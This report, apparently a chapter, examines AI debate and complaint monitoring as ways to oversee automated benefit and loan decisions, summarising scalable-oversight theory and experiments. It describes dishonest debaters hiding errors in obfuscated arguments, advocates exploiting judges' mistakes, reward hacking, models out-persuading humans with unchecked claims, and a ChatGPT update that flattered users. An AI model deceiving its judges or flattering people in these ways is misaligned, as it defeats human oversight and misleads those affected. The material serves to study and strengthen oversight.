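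3. The defender splits that figure into at most 45 days from July to September and at most 36 from October to December. The challenger disputes the figure for October to December.
4. They continue until the dispute is about a single day, 12 November, when the defender says she could work. The challenger produces a hospital record showing that she had an operation that day. The judge reads the page and rules against the defender.

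Nine splits are enough to narrow a year down to a day. The judge has checked some simple sums and read one page out of 6,000.

One day is enough because the challenger can trace a false total down to a single day. If the true total had been 171, the defender could have given true figures in every round, and the challenger would have had nothing to attack. But a defender who has to hide 15 days must hide them in some period, and the challenger keeps choosing the period that contains them.

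Two opposing advocates can help a weaker judge only if they can't revise their earlier claims. Irving and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. A critic who claims that a particular step is the first mistake accepts the earlier steps and can't later blame one of them. The judge may not know what the terms mean, but can still check whether a conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept.

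The advocates also have to be competent. A careless advocate defending a correct refusal could lose by giving one figure that was too low. And the documents have to be genuine, because a judge who reads only a single page relies on it completely.

### What the mathematics promises

A task is polynomial-time if the work it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a task is practical. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only polynomial-time questions. If one advocate supplies a proof, the judge can also answer questions in NP, the class of questions whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time.

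Irving and colleagues show that if two opposing advocates play optimally over a polynomial number of turns, a suitable polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Counting prime numbers shows how large the gain can be. There are about 10 to the power of 90 numbers with up to 300 binary digits, far too many to check one by one. If one advocate claims to know how many of them are prime, the other can dispute half of the range, then half of that half, and so on. After 300 rounds, the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

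The theorem assumes that the advocates have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges. They worry that judges may favour conclusions they already believe, or lose track of a long debate even if each step is easy. Consistent mistakes are particularly dangerous because a dishonest advocate can learn to exploit them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this risk judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

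### Arguments too large to refute

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Even a perfect judge can't solve it, and they had no solution to it.

A standard example of a false argument that an honest advocate can't reliably refute involves prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest advocate claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows the honest advocate that the number isn't prime, but not what divides it. The dishonest advocate then divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a divisor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these million claims is false. To find it, the honest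 advocate would have to factor the number, which neither side can do. The honest advocate knows that the argument is wrong but can only guess where, and will win about one time in a million.

The benefit claimant could face a similar problem. Suppose the system combines 40,000 small comparisons with other patients and concludes that she could work. Her advocate has reports from three specialists who disagree with that conclusion, but can't find the faulty comparison. The defender may not be able to find it either, in which case questioning the defender won't expose a lie.

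The judge can't reject every argument that is too large to search for mistakes, since correct arguments can be just as large. The judge also can't accept the challenger's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because an advocate with a hopeless case could say the same.

### Making the honest side's job easier

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest advocate with limited computing power can win against an opponent with no such limit. In the simplest version, one advocate writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is.

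The condition is that a human with enough time could check the entire record. A benefits system could meet it by recording each page it used, each fact it found and each rule it applied. The 40,000 comparisons might not, because a human may be unable to tell whether any one of them is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that very powerful systems may do work that nobody can write out in a checkable form of manageable length.

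The method also allows for people who disagree with each other. In one example, an advocate reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find it clearly flawed. If the opponent objects, a panel votes, and the advocate wins if the result is close to 75%. This works only if small shifts in people's judgments can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

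The number of human judgments can be fixed and still be very large. If shifting everyone's judgments by one percentage point changes the chance of a conclusion by at most one point, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgments to settle one objection. The researchers wanted to prove that this number doesn't grow with the length of the work, but a usable procedure would need far fewer judgments.

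*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses obfuscation by no longer making the challenger find the flaw. The defender splits the argument into smaller claims, and the challenger estimates how likely each one is to be true. The defender must then choose an estimate and show that it is wrong.

In the prime number example, the challenger can estimate that each of the million ranges has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor. These estimates are consistent with a number that has one hidden divisor. The dishonest defender can't show that any of them is noticeably wrong, so the obfuscation no longer helps.

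However, an honest defender would face the same difficulty if the number really were prime. No range would then contain a divisor, but nobody could show that the chance of finding one in each range was zero rather than one in a million. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such tiny differences.

It also guarantees honest answers only on average, across many questions. That may be enough for training a model, but it is little help to a claimant whose case is one of the exceptions.

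### How many checks a human has to make

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It puts the figure at around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, where a bit is a single yes-or-no answer. In the paper's main method, most of those bits locate the disputed step, and the judge then looks at three values there. The total grows slowly with the length of the calculation, and one with a trillion steps would need about 43 bits.

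These figures assume advocates with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. They show that reading the debate need not be the bottleneck, but they don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) does address that problem, with a guarantee that holds for each individual question. The challenger can object that an argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few wrong claims would overturn it. If the argument passes this test, the challenger picks one of its claims at random, favoring the ones that matter most, and the debate moves on to that claim.

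Suppose the law treats someone as fit for work if she could work in most of the past 99 weeks, and the defender says she could work in 66 of them. If the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger who doesn't know which ones are false can pick a claim at random and will hit a false one about 26% of the time or more.

If the defender says that she could work in only 50 of the weeks, a single false claim could reverse the result, and checking one claim at random would find it just 2% of the time. The challenger can object that this argument is too sensitive, and the defender loses.

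A large file may need several rounds of this. If each of 99 weekly claims rests on 99 smaller ones, and each of those on 99 records, there are about 970,000 records. With at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of the three levels, one debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a wrong refusal. About 190 debates, each ending in one human check, would expose it with 95% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for it.

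Making 190 checks is far less work than reading the file, but it is still a lot for a small benefit. The sensitivity rule is also poorly suited to the law, which is full of thresholds. Fifty weeks out of 99 is a majority, so a correct refusal could still lose because it was correct by only one week.

The structure of the legal test also affects how easily a judge can find a mistake. An agency that refuses a claim because one condition isn't met has to defend only one top-level finding. An award that depends on ten conditions fails if any of them is unmet, but a judge can check all ten. If a conclusion depends on 10,000 steps all being right, random checks are unlikely to find a single mistake.

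### Debate and the courtroom

Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate, because lawyers and expert witnesses also explain specialised matters to judges and jurors who lack their knowledge. But the two differ in ways that matter for an appeal.

| | Typical civil court | AI debate as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | People or organisations with something to gain or lose | Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model |
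| Positions | Each lawyer argues for a client | Each system chooses its answer, and both may choose the same one |
| Payment and instructions | Each party usually pays and instructs its own lawyer | The developer runs both systems |
| Evidence | A court can order a party to hand over documents | Both systems see the same material and show parts of it to the judge |
| Burden of proof | Usually on the party making the claim, who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced | None by default; the judge picks the better side |
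| Misleading the judge | Courts and professional bodies can punish lawyers who do it knowingly | The other system exposes it, and the judge can penalise it |

In an appeal, an agency that supplied both its own advocate and the claimant's could give its own the better model or more computing time. Debate needs advocates of roughly equal strength, which Irving and colleagues achieve by using the same model for both. A tribunal could run both advocates itself, with equal resources, and bill the agency. Two copies of one model may miss the same flaw, though, so the claimant should also be free to bring a different system or a human lawyer.

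Irving and colleagues suggest letting each system read the other's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, because this would make intentional lies easy to discover. This is harmless in training, but in an appeal it could show the agency's advocate what the claimant told her own advocate in confidence.

Letting the advocates choose their own positions is also a problem. Neither would have to argue for something false, but the claimant's advocate might decide that the agency was right, leaving no one to argue her case. A better rule would require her advocate to present the strongest case it honestly can and forbid it from asserting facts it has good reason to think are false. It could still warn her privately that she was likely to lose.

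The claimant's advocate would need the whole file, including documents the system ignored, but some facts aren't in any file. Irving and colleagues point out that two advocates can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin. If the only evidence that the claimant was in too much pain to work on 12 November is her own word, further rounds of debate won't help. The judge has to hear her and decide whether to believe her.

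In the original design, an advocate loses if the other side refutes any one of its points, and abandoning a line of argument counts as a defeat. This rule is fair to the agency if its refusal depends on every step of its argument, but unfair to a claimant with three independent grounds of challenge, who should lose only the ground that fails.

The burden of proof determines who is harmed by an obfuscated argument. If the claimant must show where the refusal went wrong, the agency wins whenever its system produces an argument too large to search for errors. If the agency must justify the refusal in steps that hold up when challenged, the same argument fails, but some people will get benefits they weren't entitled to. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a similar fallback, in which judges decide a debate only when one side has proved its case, although this makes the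 method less powerful. The burden should normally fall on the agency, because it chose the system and can require simpler arguments from it.

### When both sides agree on the facts

Suppose the records show that on 12 November the claimant stayed in bed and answered two work emails. The advocates agree on this but disagree about whether she was "too ill to work". Neither is lying, so the judge no longer benefits from lies being easier to refute than to tell.

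The theory of debate mostly avoids this difficulty by treating whatever the human judge would say as the right answer. This makes sense for training a model to do what people want. But in law, two claimants who each sent two emails from bed should get the same answer whoever hears their cases, and the Texas bail study showed how often magistrates disagree about similar cases.

A tribunal could instead separate the legal question from the debate about the facts. After hearing both sides, it would decide once whether occasional emails count as work and publish the answer for use in later debates. AI advocates could help by showing which earlier rulings each interpretation contradicts and how many claimants it would exclude. These are factual claims, so the opposing advocate can refute them if they are false.

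Some legal standards don't reduce to a rule like this. To decide whether a claimant had a "reasonable" excuse for a late form, a judge may have to weigh her illness, the length of the delay and the warnings she received. A debate that follows only one of these points could give it too much weight. Irving and colleagues suggest that one advocate summarise the overall balance and the other challenge any part of it, but they aren't sure that this works in general. If the considerations are almost evenly balanced, a small change in the weight of any one reverses the result. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the challenger could then defeat either conclusion by arguing that it is too sensitive to such changes, and the judge would have to decide without the debate's help.

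## What experiments with AI advocates have found

Researchers have tested whether two opposing advocates help weaker judges, both people and AI models, get more answers right. Debate has helped some judges but not others, and people who read debates still made far more mistakes than an appeal body could accept.

In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't, and the debates made weaker judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and debate helped those judges little or unevenly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked, not from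 better checking.

An appeal can resemble either experiment. A judge with one afternoon for 6,000 pages needs someone to find the right page. The evidence that debate helps is weaker when the judge has already read a two-page argument and needs help deciding whether it is sound.

### Two advocates compared with one

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

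Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate about supersonic flight, one copy pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to decide which copy sounded right.

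A comparison group could question a single advocate, which argued for the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the other half.

| | Debate (92 people) | Single advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 | 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

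Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, while 11% of those who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. If people had simply guessed again, the two rates would have been about equal.

A single advocate moved people towards the truth and away from it at similar rates, 41% and 44%. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their confidence rose more than it did after a debate.

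With only 92 people, the debate score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment doesn't establish that people who read a debate do better than chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements without having experts verify them. The questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because answering them required long chains of reasoning.

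Debate also didn't fully overcome mistaken beliefs. Some participants started with the wrong general picture, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, and such participants didn't end up above 48% in any of the experiments. A judge who assumes from the start that most claimants exaggerate may be similarly hard to correct.

The single advocate was a harder test for reviewers than most decision letters, because it was wrong half the time. If an operator's system is right in 80% of appealed cases, a reviewer who always trusts its letter will be wrong in only 20%.

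### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues also simulated panels by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The gain from voting is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 62% of the time. It would take about 41 such judges to reach 85%. No appeal body can assign 41 people to a benefit claim, and their errors wouldn't be independent if the same argument misled them.

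In another experiment, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A tribunal that combines a lawyer and a doctor would probably gain more from discussion than a few strangers who know nothing about the subject, but its members could still record their votes before they talk.

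Confidence was more informative after a debate than after a single advocate. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate. When they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, they were right 74% of the time. At 85 or more, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in only 28% of judgments. A judge who overturns decisions only when confident would therefore make fewer mistakes but leave most decisions unchanged.

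### What 58% or 65% would do to real decisions

Reviewers with accuracy this low could do a great deal of harm, though neither figure is a forecast for appeals. By the break-even calculation, a judge who is right 58% of the time reduces errors only if more than 42% of the appealed decisions are wrong. For a panel that is right 65% of the time, the threshold is 35%.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong, and judges are equally accurate on right and wrong decisions. Judges with 58% accuracy would fix 116 errors and overturn 336 correct decisions, so errors would rise from 200 to 420. Panels with 65% accuracy would fix 130 errors and overturn 280 correct decisions, leaving 350 errors.

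A sensible judge would also consider how often appealed decisions turn out to be wrong. If the usual rate is 20%, and a debate persuades a judge who is right 58% of the time that a decision is wrong, the probability of an error rises only to about 26%. It rises to 32% for a panel that is right 65% of the time, and to 43% for a confident judge who is right 75% of the time. Even at 43%, overturning the decision makes sense only if leaving a wrong decision in place is at least 1.3 times as bad as overturning a correct one. At 26%, it would have to be nearly three times as bad.

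Debate at this level of accuracy would be better used to choose which cases to examine more closely. If a debate suggests a mistake, the tribunal could request the original records or call the claimant's doctor before deciding.

Real judges have an advantage over the participants because they can open the file, check a citation and question the claimant. But they also know which side the operator is on, and Recchia and colleagues consider it ideal for the judge not to know which answer the system favours.

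A tribunal could partly arrange this by asking the judge whether a claimant was ill for 171 days or 186, without revealing which figure the agency used. The judge would record an answer before learning the agency's figure and how often such figures are wrong. This keeps the agency's reputation from influencing how the judge reads the evidence, but still lets it count in the final decision.

### One independent critic

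Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, with AI models in every role. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model acted as a critic and decided for itself whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic.

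The experiment scored judges by giving equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before.

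An appeal needs this balance. Nobody knows whether human reviewers would respond in the same way, but if they did, they would uphold 15 to 20 fewer of the 200 wrong decisions in the earlier example without overturning many more correct ones.

The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. One of those judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Because the two conditions failed together and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

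Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later exchanges left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. On the programming problems, using a second advocate for the answer instead of a critic didn't improve the verdicts as much, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain.

In an appeal, a single critique could save the reviewer a lot of time. A critic might write, "The refusal relies on page 212, which describes a different patient," and the reviewer can check this by opening page 212. Reading six speeches about the same page would take longer and add no useful information.

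More rounds may still help when the objection is hard to check. If the critic claims that the agency's total is too low but can't name a missing day, the reviewer needs a way to narrow the dispute. The programming problems and puzzles were short enough that a good critic could usually give a concrete reason, such as an input that made the program fail.

A critic that is free to agree with a decision is less useful to a claimant than an advocate that must argue her case. Elasky and colleagues found that when critics were wrong, they had usually accepted a bad answer rather than invented an objection. If a critic makes the same mistake as the system that refused the claim, the refusal appears to have been confirmed twice. An appeal body should consider the critic's assessment alongside the claimant's own objection, and should still review the case when the critic agrees with the refusal.

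In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within three points of the critic. They improved by adopting its better judgment and added little accuracy of their own. A human reviewer could still contribute by hearing the claimant and applying the law, but whoever chooses the critic would largely determine how many hidden mistakes come to light on appeal.

### AI models as judges

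An appeal body might want to save money by having a weaker but trusted AI model judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested several such models as judges of their scientific debates, and the results varied widely. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

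These models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had less to learn from the debates and more chances to be misled. A model judging a claimant's private records wouldn't have learned the answers in training, so it might gain more from a debate, as judges did in the experiments with hidden texts.

Panels of AI judges did better when their members varied. The researchers gave each panel's members a mixture of correct and mistaken beliefs, then let them discuss the debate. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when three copies of one model had to agree. It rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that used different models and personas and didn't have to agree. Because the personas varied along with the models, the different models may not account for all of the improvement. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference on its own.

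### Advocates who outclass the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen grows. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, neither side's ability made much difference.

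"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also estimates the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first and last models, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time with debate and at most 13.5% with the other three games. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would expect to score about 10 points out of 11. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

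Every link in the chain has to work, so two links that each succeed 72% of the time succeed together about 52% of the time. The calculation assumes a particular relationship between general ability and skill at each game, and it concerns AI systems supervising one another, so an appeal body can't use it to estimate how often its judges will be right. It is still a reason to test again whenever the operator installs a stronger system.

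There is less doubt that AI models can persuade better than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. In a separate experiment, a model increased charity donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

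The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and speed, it made 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Listeners mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. People whose AI conversation partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied. The effect on opinions had mostly faded five to ten months later, which is too late to help a judge who rules the same afternoon.

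These conversations had no opposing advocate and concerned political opinions, not evidence in a file. They are most relevant to an appeal where the agency uses an AI advocate and the claimant brings a human lawyer. Giving both sides the same word limit and the same time to reply would remove much of the AI's advantage. Limiting the number of factual claims and requiring a page reference for each would also make it easier for the judge to check them all.

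Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used an AI judge to test four models on 145 moral and other subjective questions. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. An appeal body can avoid this by having both sides submit each round at the same time.

Models in that study were also more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. If a claimant's advocate is a copy of the system that wrongly refused her, it may reach the same wrong conclusion and so argue her case less persuasively. This is another reason to let her bring a different system.

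Training can widen the gap in skill because advocates can learn to exploit a judge's errors. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less exploitation with suitably constrained debate than when a single model trained against the same weak judge.

### Trying advocates on old appeals

No professional judge or arbitrator decided a real legal dispute in these experiments. The human judges spent minutes on short texts about science or politics, and the AI judges mostly marked answers that a computer could check. The experiments did not test how advocates affect judgments about whether an excuse is reasonable or whether a claimant is telling the truth about her pain. They also did not test whether reviewers who handle fifty cases a week would keep checking a critic that is usually right.

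An appeal body could use old appeals to test whether a critique or debate helps its reviewers. It would randomly give reviewers the decision alone, the decision with one independent critique, or a full debate, and allow everyone the same total time. It would count wrong decisions upheld and correct decisions overturned separately, because a method that reduces one can increase the other.

The cases should include some in which the critic wrongly agrees with the operator. The body could also plant a few critiques that cite real pages for things those pages don't contain, and record whether reviewers open the pages. If most reviewers don't, better critics won't improve their ability to catch a critic's mistakes.

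Such a trial needs many more judgments than the experiments with people have included. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 85% to 90%, it would need about 680 cases in each group, even if every judgment were independent.

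## Using complaints from affected people to detect errors

Appeals, critiques and debates deal with one decision at a time. A regulator can also count the complaints about a system and look for patterns, without having to follow the system's reasoning in any particular case.

Complaints, like appeals, can supply facts that the system and the reviewer lack, for example that the man sending money to a benefit claimant is her brother. Other facts emerge only after the decision. A rejected borrower may get a similar loan elsewhere and repay it on time, and the lender that turned him away won't find out unless he reports it.

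One such report proves little, since even a sound lending rule rejects many people who would have repaid, but several hundred might show that the lender rejects reliable borrowers from one region far more often than those from other regions. The fine against Uber also began with a complaint on behalf of many drivers.

### Testing complaints as they arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for finding such patterns while complaints are still coming in. Whoever runs the test has to know what share of all decisions concerns each group, such as women under 25. If a group's share of complaints is much larger than its share of decisions, the system may be treating that group worse.

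An ordinary significance test assumes that someone looks at the data only once. Anyone who repeats it after every complaint will eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test allows for repeated checks, and one version works like a series of bets.

Suppose a group receives 10% of decisions but files 20% of complaints. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets that the group complains more than its share. Each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 2, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 8/9. If the group filed only 10% of complaints, the bet would be fair, because the gains and losses would cancel out on average. Ville's inequality shows that a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning 1 euro into 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the group files more than 10% of complaints.

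The group actually files 20% of the complaints, so the money grows by about 4.5% per complaint and typically reaches 20 after about 67 complaints, 13 or 14 of them from the group.

A regulator rarely knows in advance which group to watch. Testing 50 groups at once creates 50 opportunities for a false alarm, so the threshold for each group rises from 20 to 1,000. The test then needs about 156 complaints. Even with 10,000 groups, it needs only about 275, because the test statistic grows exponentially as complaints accumulate. Small groups are a bigger problem. If a group receives 1% of decisions and files 2% of complaints, the test needs about 765 complaints even with a threshold of 20.

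This example assumes that the gambler knew what share to bet on. Dai and colleagues' version adjusts its bets as complaints arrive, so it will usually need more complaints to raise an alarm. It can also be set to raise an alarm only if a group's share of complaints is, say, more than 1.2 times its share of decisions.

### When more complaints mean more errors

A group can file a disproportionate share of complaints even when the system treats it no worse than others. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 10,000 of them about the group, and gets 4% wrong both inside and outside the group. That makes 400 wrong decisions about the group and 3,600 about everyone else. If 4.5% of the wronged people in the group complain, perhaps because a union helps them, compared with 2% of the others, the group files 18 complaints and everyone else files 72. The group then accounts for 20% of complaints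 but only 10% of decisions.

Complaint counts can also hide real harm. Suppose the system gets 8% of decisions about the group wrong, twice the rate for everyone else, but only 1% of the wronged people in the group complain, half the rate for everyone else. The group then files 8 of the 80 complaints, which matches its 10% share of decisions, so the test misses the higher error rate.

Dai and colleagues set out two conditions under which complaints reveal harm. The first is a limit on how readily a group complains. Let β be the group's share of complaints divided by its share of decisions, and suppose the group makes at most *b* times as many complaints per harm as the population average. The group's rate of harm is then at least β/*b* times the average. If β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. In the example with 18 and 72 complaints, β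 and *b* are both 2, so β/*b* is 1 and the complaints are no evidence of extra harm.

The second condition lets a regulator estimate what share of the group has suffered harm. Let *t* be how often harmed members of the group complain and *f* how often unharmed members do, each as a multiple of the population's average complaint rate. If *t* is larger than *f*, the share harmed is at least (β − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). If β is 1.5, *f* is 1 and *t* is 2, at least half of the group has suffered harm. But if *t* is 6, the minimum falls to 10%. Complaints alone can't show which value of *t* is right, so the estimate's accuracy depends on other evidence about who complains.

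### Vaccine side effects and refused mortgages

The United States collects reports of possible vaccine side effects in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some events. Dai and colleagues replayed the reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, looking for any group with more than twice its share of reports.

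The betting test raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and about boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Studies confirming that young men were at greatest risk came out later that year and in 2022. The test might therefore have found the pattern sooner, though the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect.

Mortgage refusals are closer to the decisions people appeal. There was no suitable record of complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated one from American lending data for 2019. Journalists had already found racial disparities in this data among applicants with similar finances. The researchers counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. They tested 115 groups defined by age, sex and race, under three assumptions about who complains.

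| Who complains | Complaints before an alarm at 1.2 times the group's share | Harm in the flagged group, compared with average | Complaints before an alarm at 1.8 times the group's share | Harm in the flagged group, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 | 1.89 times |
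| Mostly refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

These are averages over 100 runs of the betting test, though one run in the 16,425 cell never raised an alarm. The test found groups with real disparities even when the people with the weakest cases complained most. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged suffered only 1.05 times the average harm.

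Higher thresholds required far more complaints, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low one and raising it as evidence accumulates.

The simulation is limited evidence about appeals for two reasons. First, a refusal can be right even if the applicant's debts were manageable, since the lender may have had other good reasons. Second, if every refused applicant complains, the complaints only reproduce the lender's refusal figures, which a regulator could demand directly. Complaints add information when people who know a decision was wrong are more likely to complain than people who don't.

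### From complaints to action

Someone has to collect the complaints and act on an alarm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) develops a proposal for this that first appeared in June 2025. People report their experiences with one AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. Most databases of AI incidents collect news stories about many systems, so they can't show how often one lender's model fails a particular group.

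The administrator could be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. The maker can fix a fault quickly but may prefer to ignore it. A charity has less reason to ignore the fault, but it can't change the system and usually doesn't know how many decisions the system makes about each group. A regulator with the power to demand those figures seems the best choice for decisions about loans and benefits.

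One model for the proposal is vaccine safety monitoring, in which officials investigate side effects that people report more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Another is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. A driver who depends on a platform for work would need similar protection before complaining about it.

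Collecting complaints achieves much less if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these findings.

Their proposal describes several working examples, though none is a complete system for contesting decisions:

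- In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining online. The updated model flattered people, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication.
- A hospital system analysed clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments, and found types of error that might endanger patients.
- FairFare collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Its figures helped drivers organise and contributed to legislation.

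The ChatGPT complaints spread partly because the model's answers were funny or shocking and nearly every user could get one. A benefits system that misreads the records of people with two employers is unlikely to attract the same attention. Dai and colleagues don't know of any public scheme like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI systems.

Outside schemes are also hard to sustain. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists. Many such projects rely on grants, while the systems they monitor may run for decades.

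### The right to complain under the AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. These authorities check whether AI systems comply with the law. The European Commission's *Recital 170* says this right adds to the remedies people already have under EU and national law.

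The right to complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act is weaker than an appeal because it doesn't entitle the complainant to a new decision. Authorities must ensure that complaints are "taken into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities" and handle them under their own procedures. The right also covers only breaches of the Act, and a system can wrongly refuse someone without breaching it.

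The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes an online form that sends complaints to the Commission's AI Office. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the form covers, with some exceptions, systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. A customer rejected by a German bank would probably complain to the financial regulator BaFin, which remains responsible for the financial sector (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

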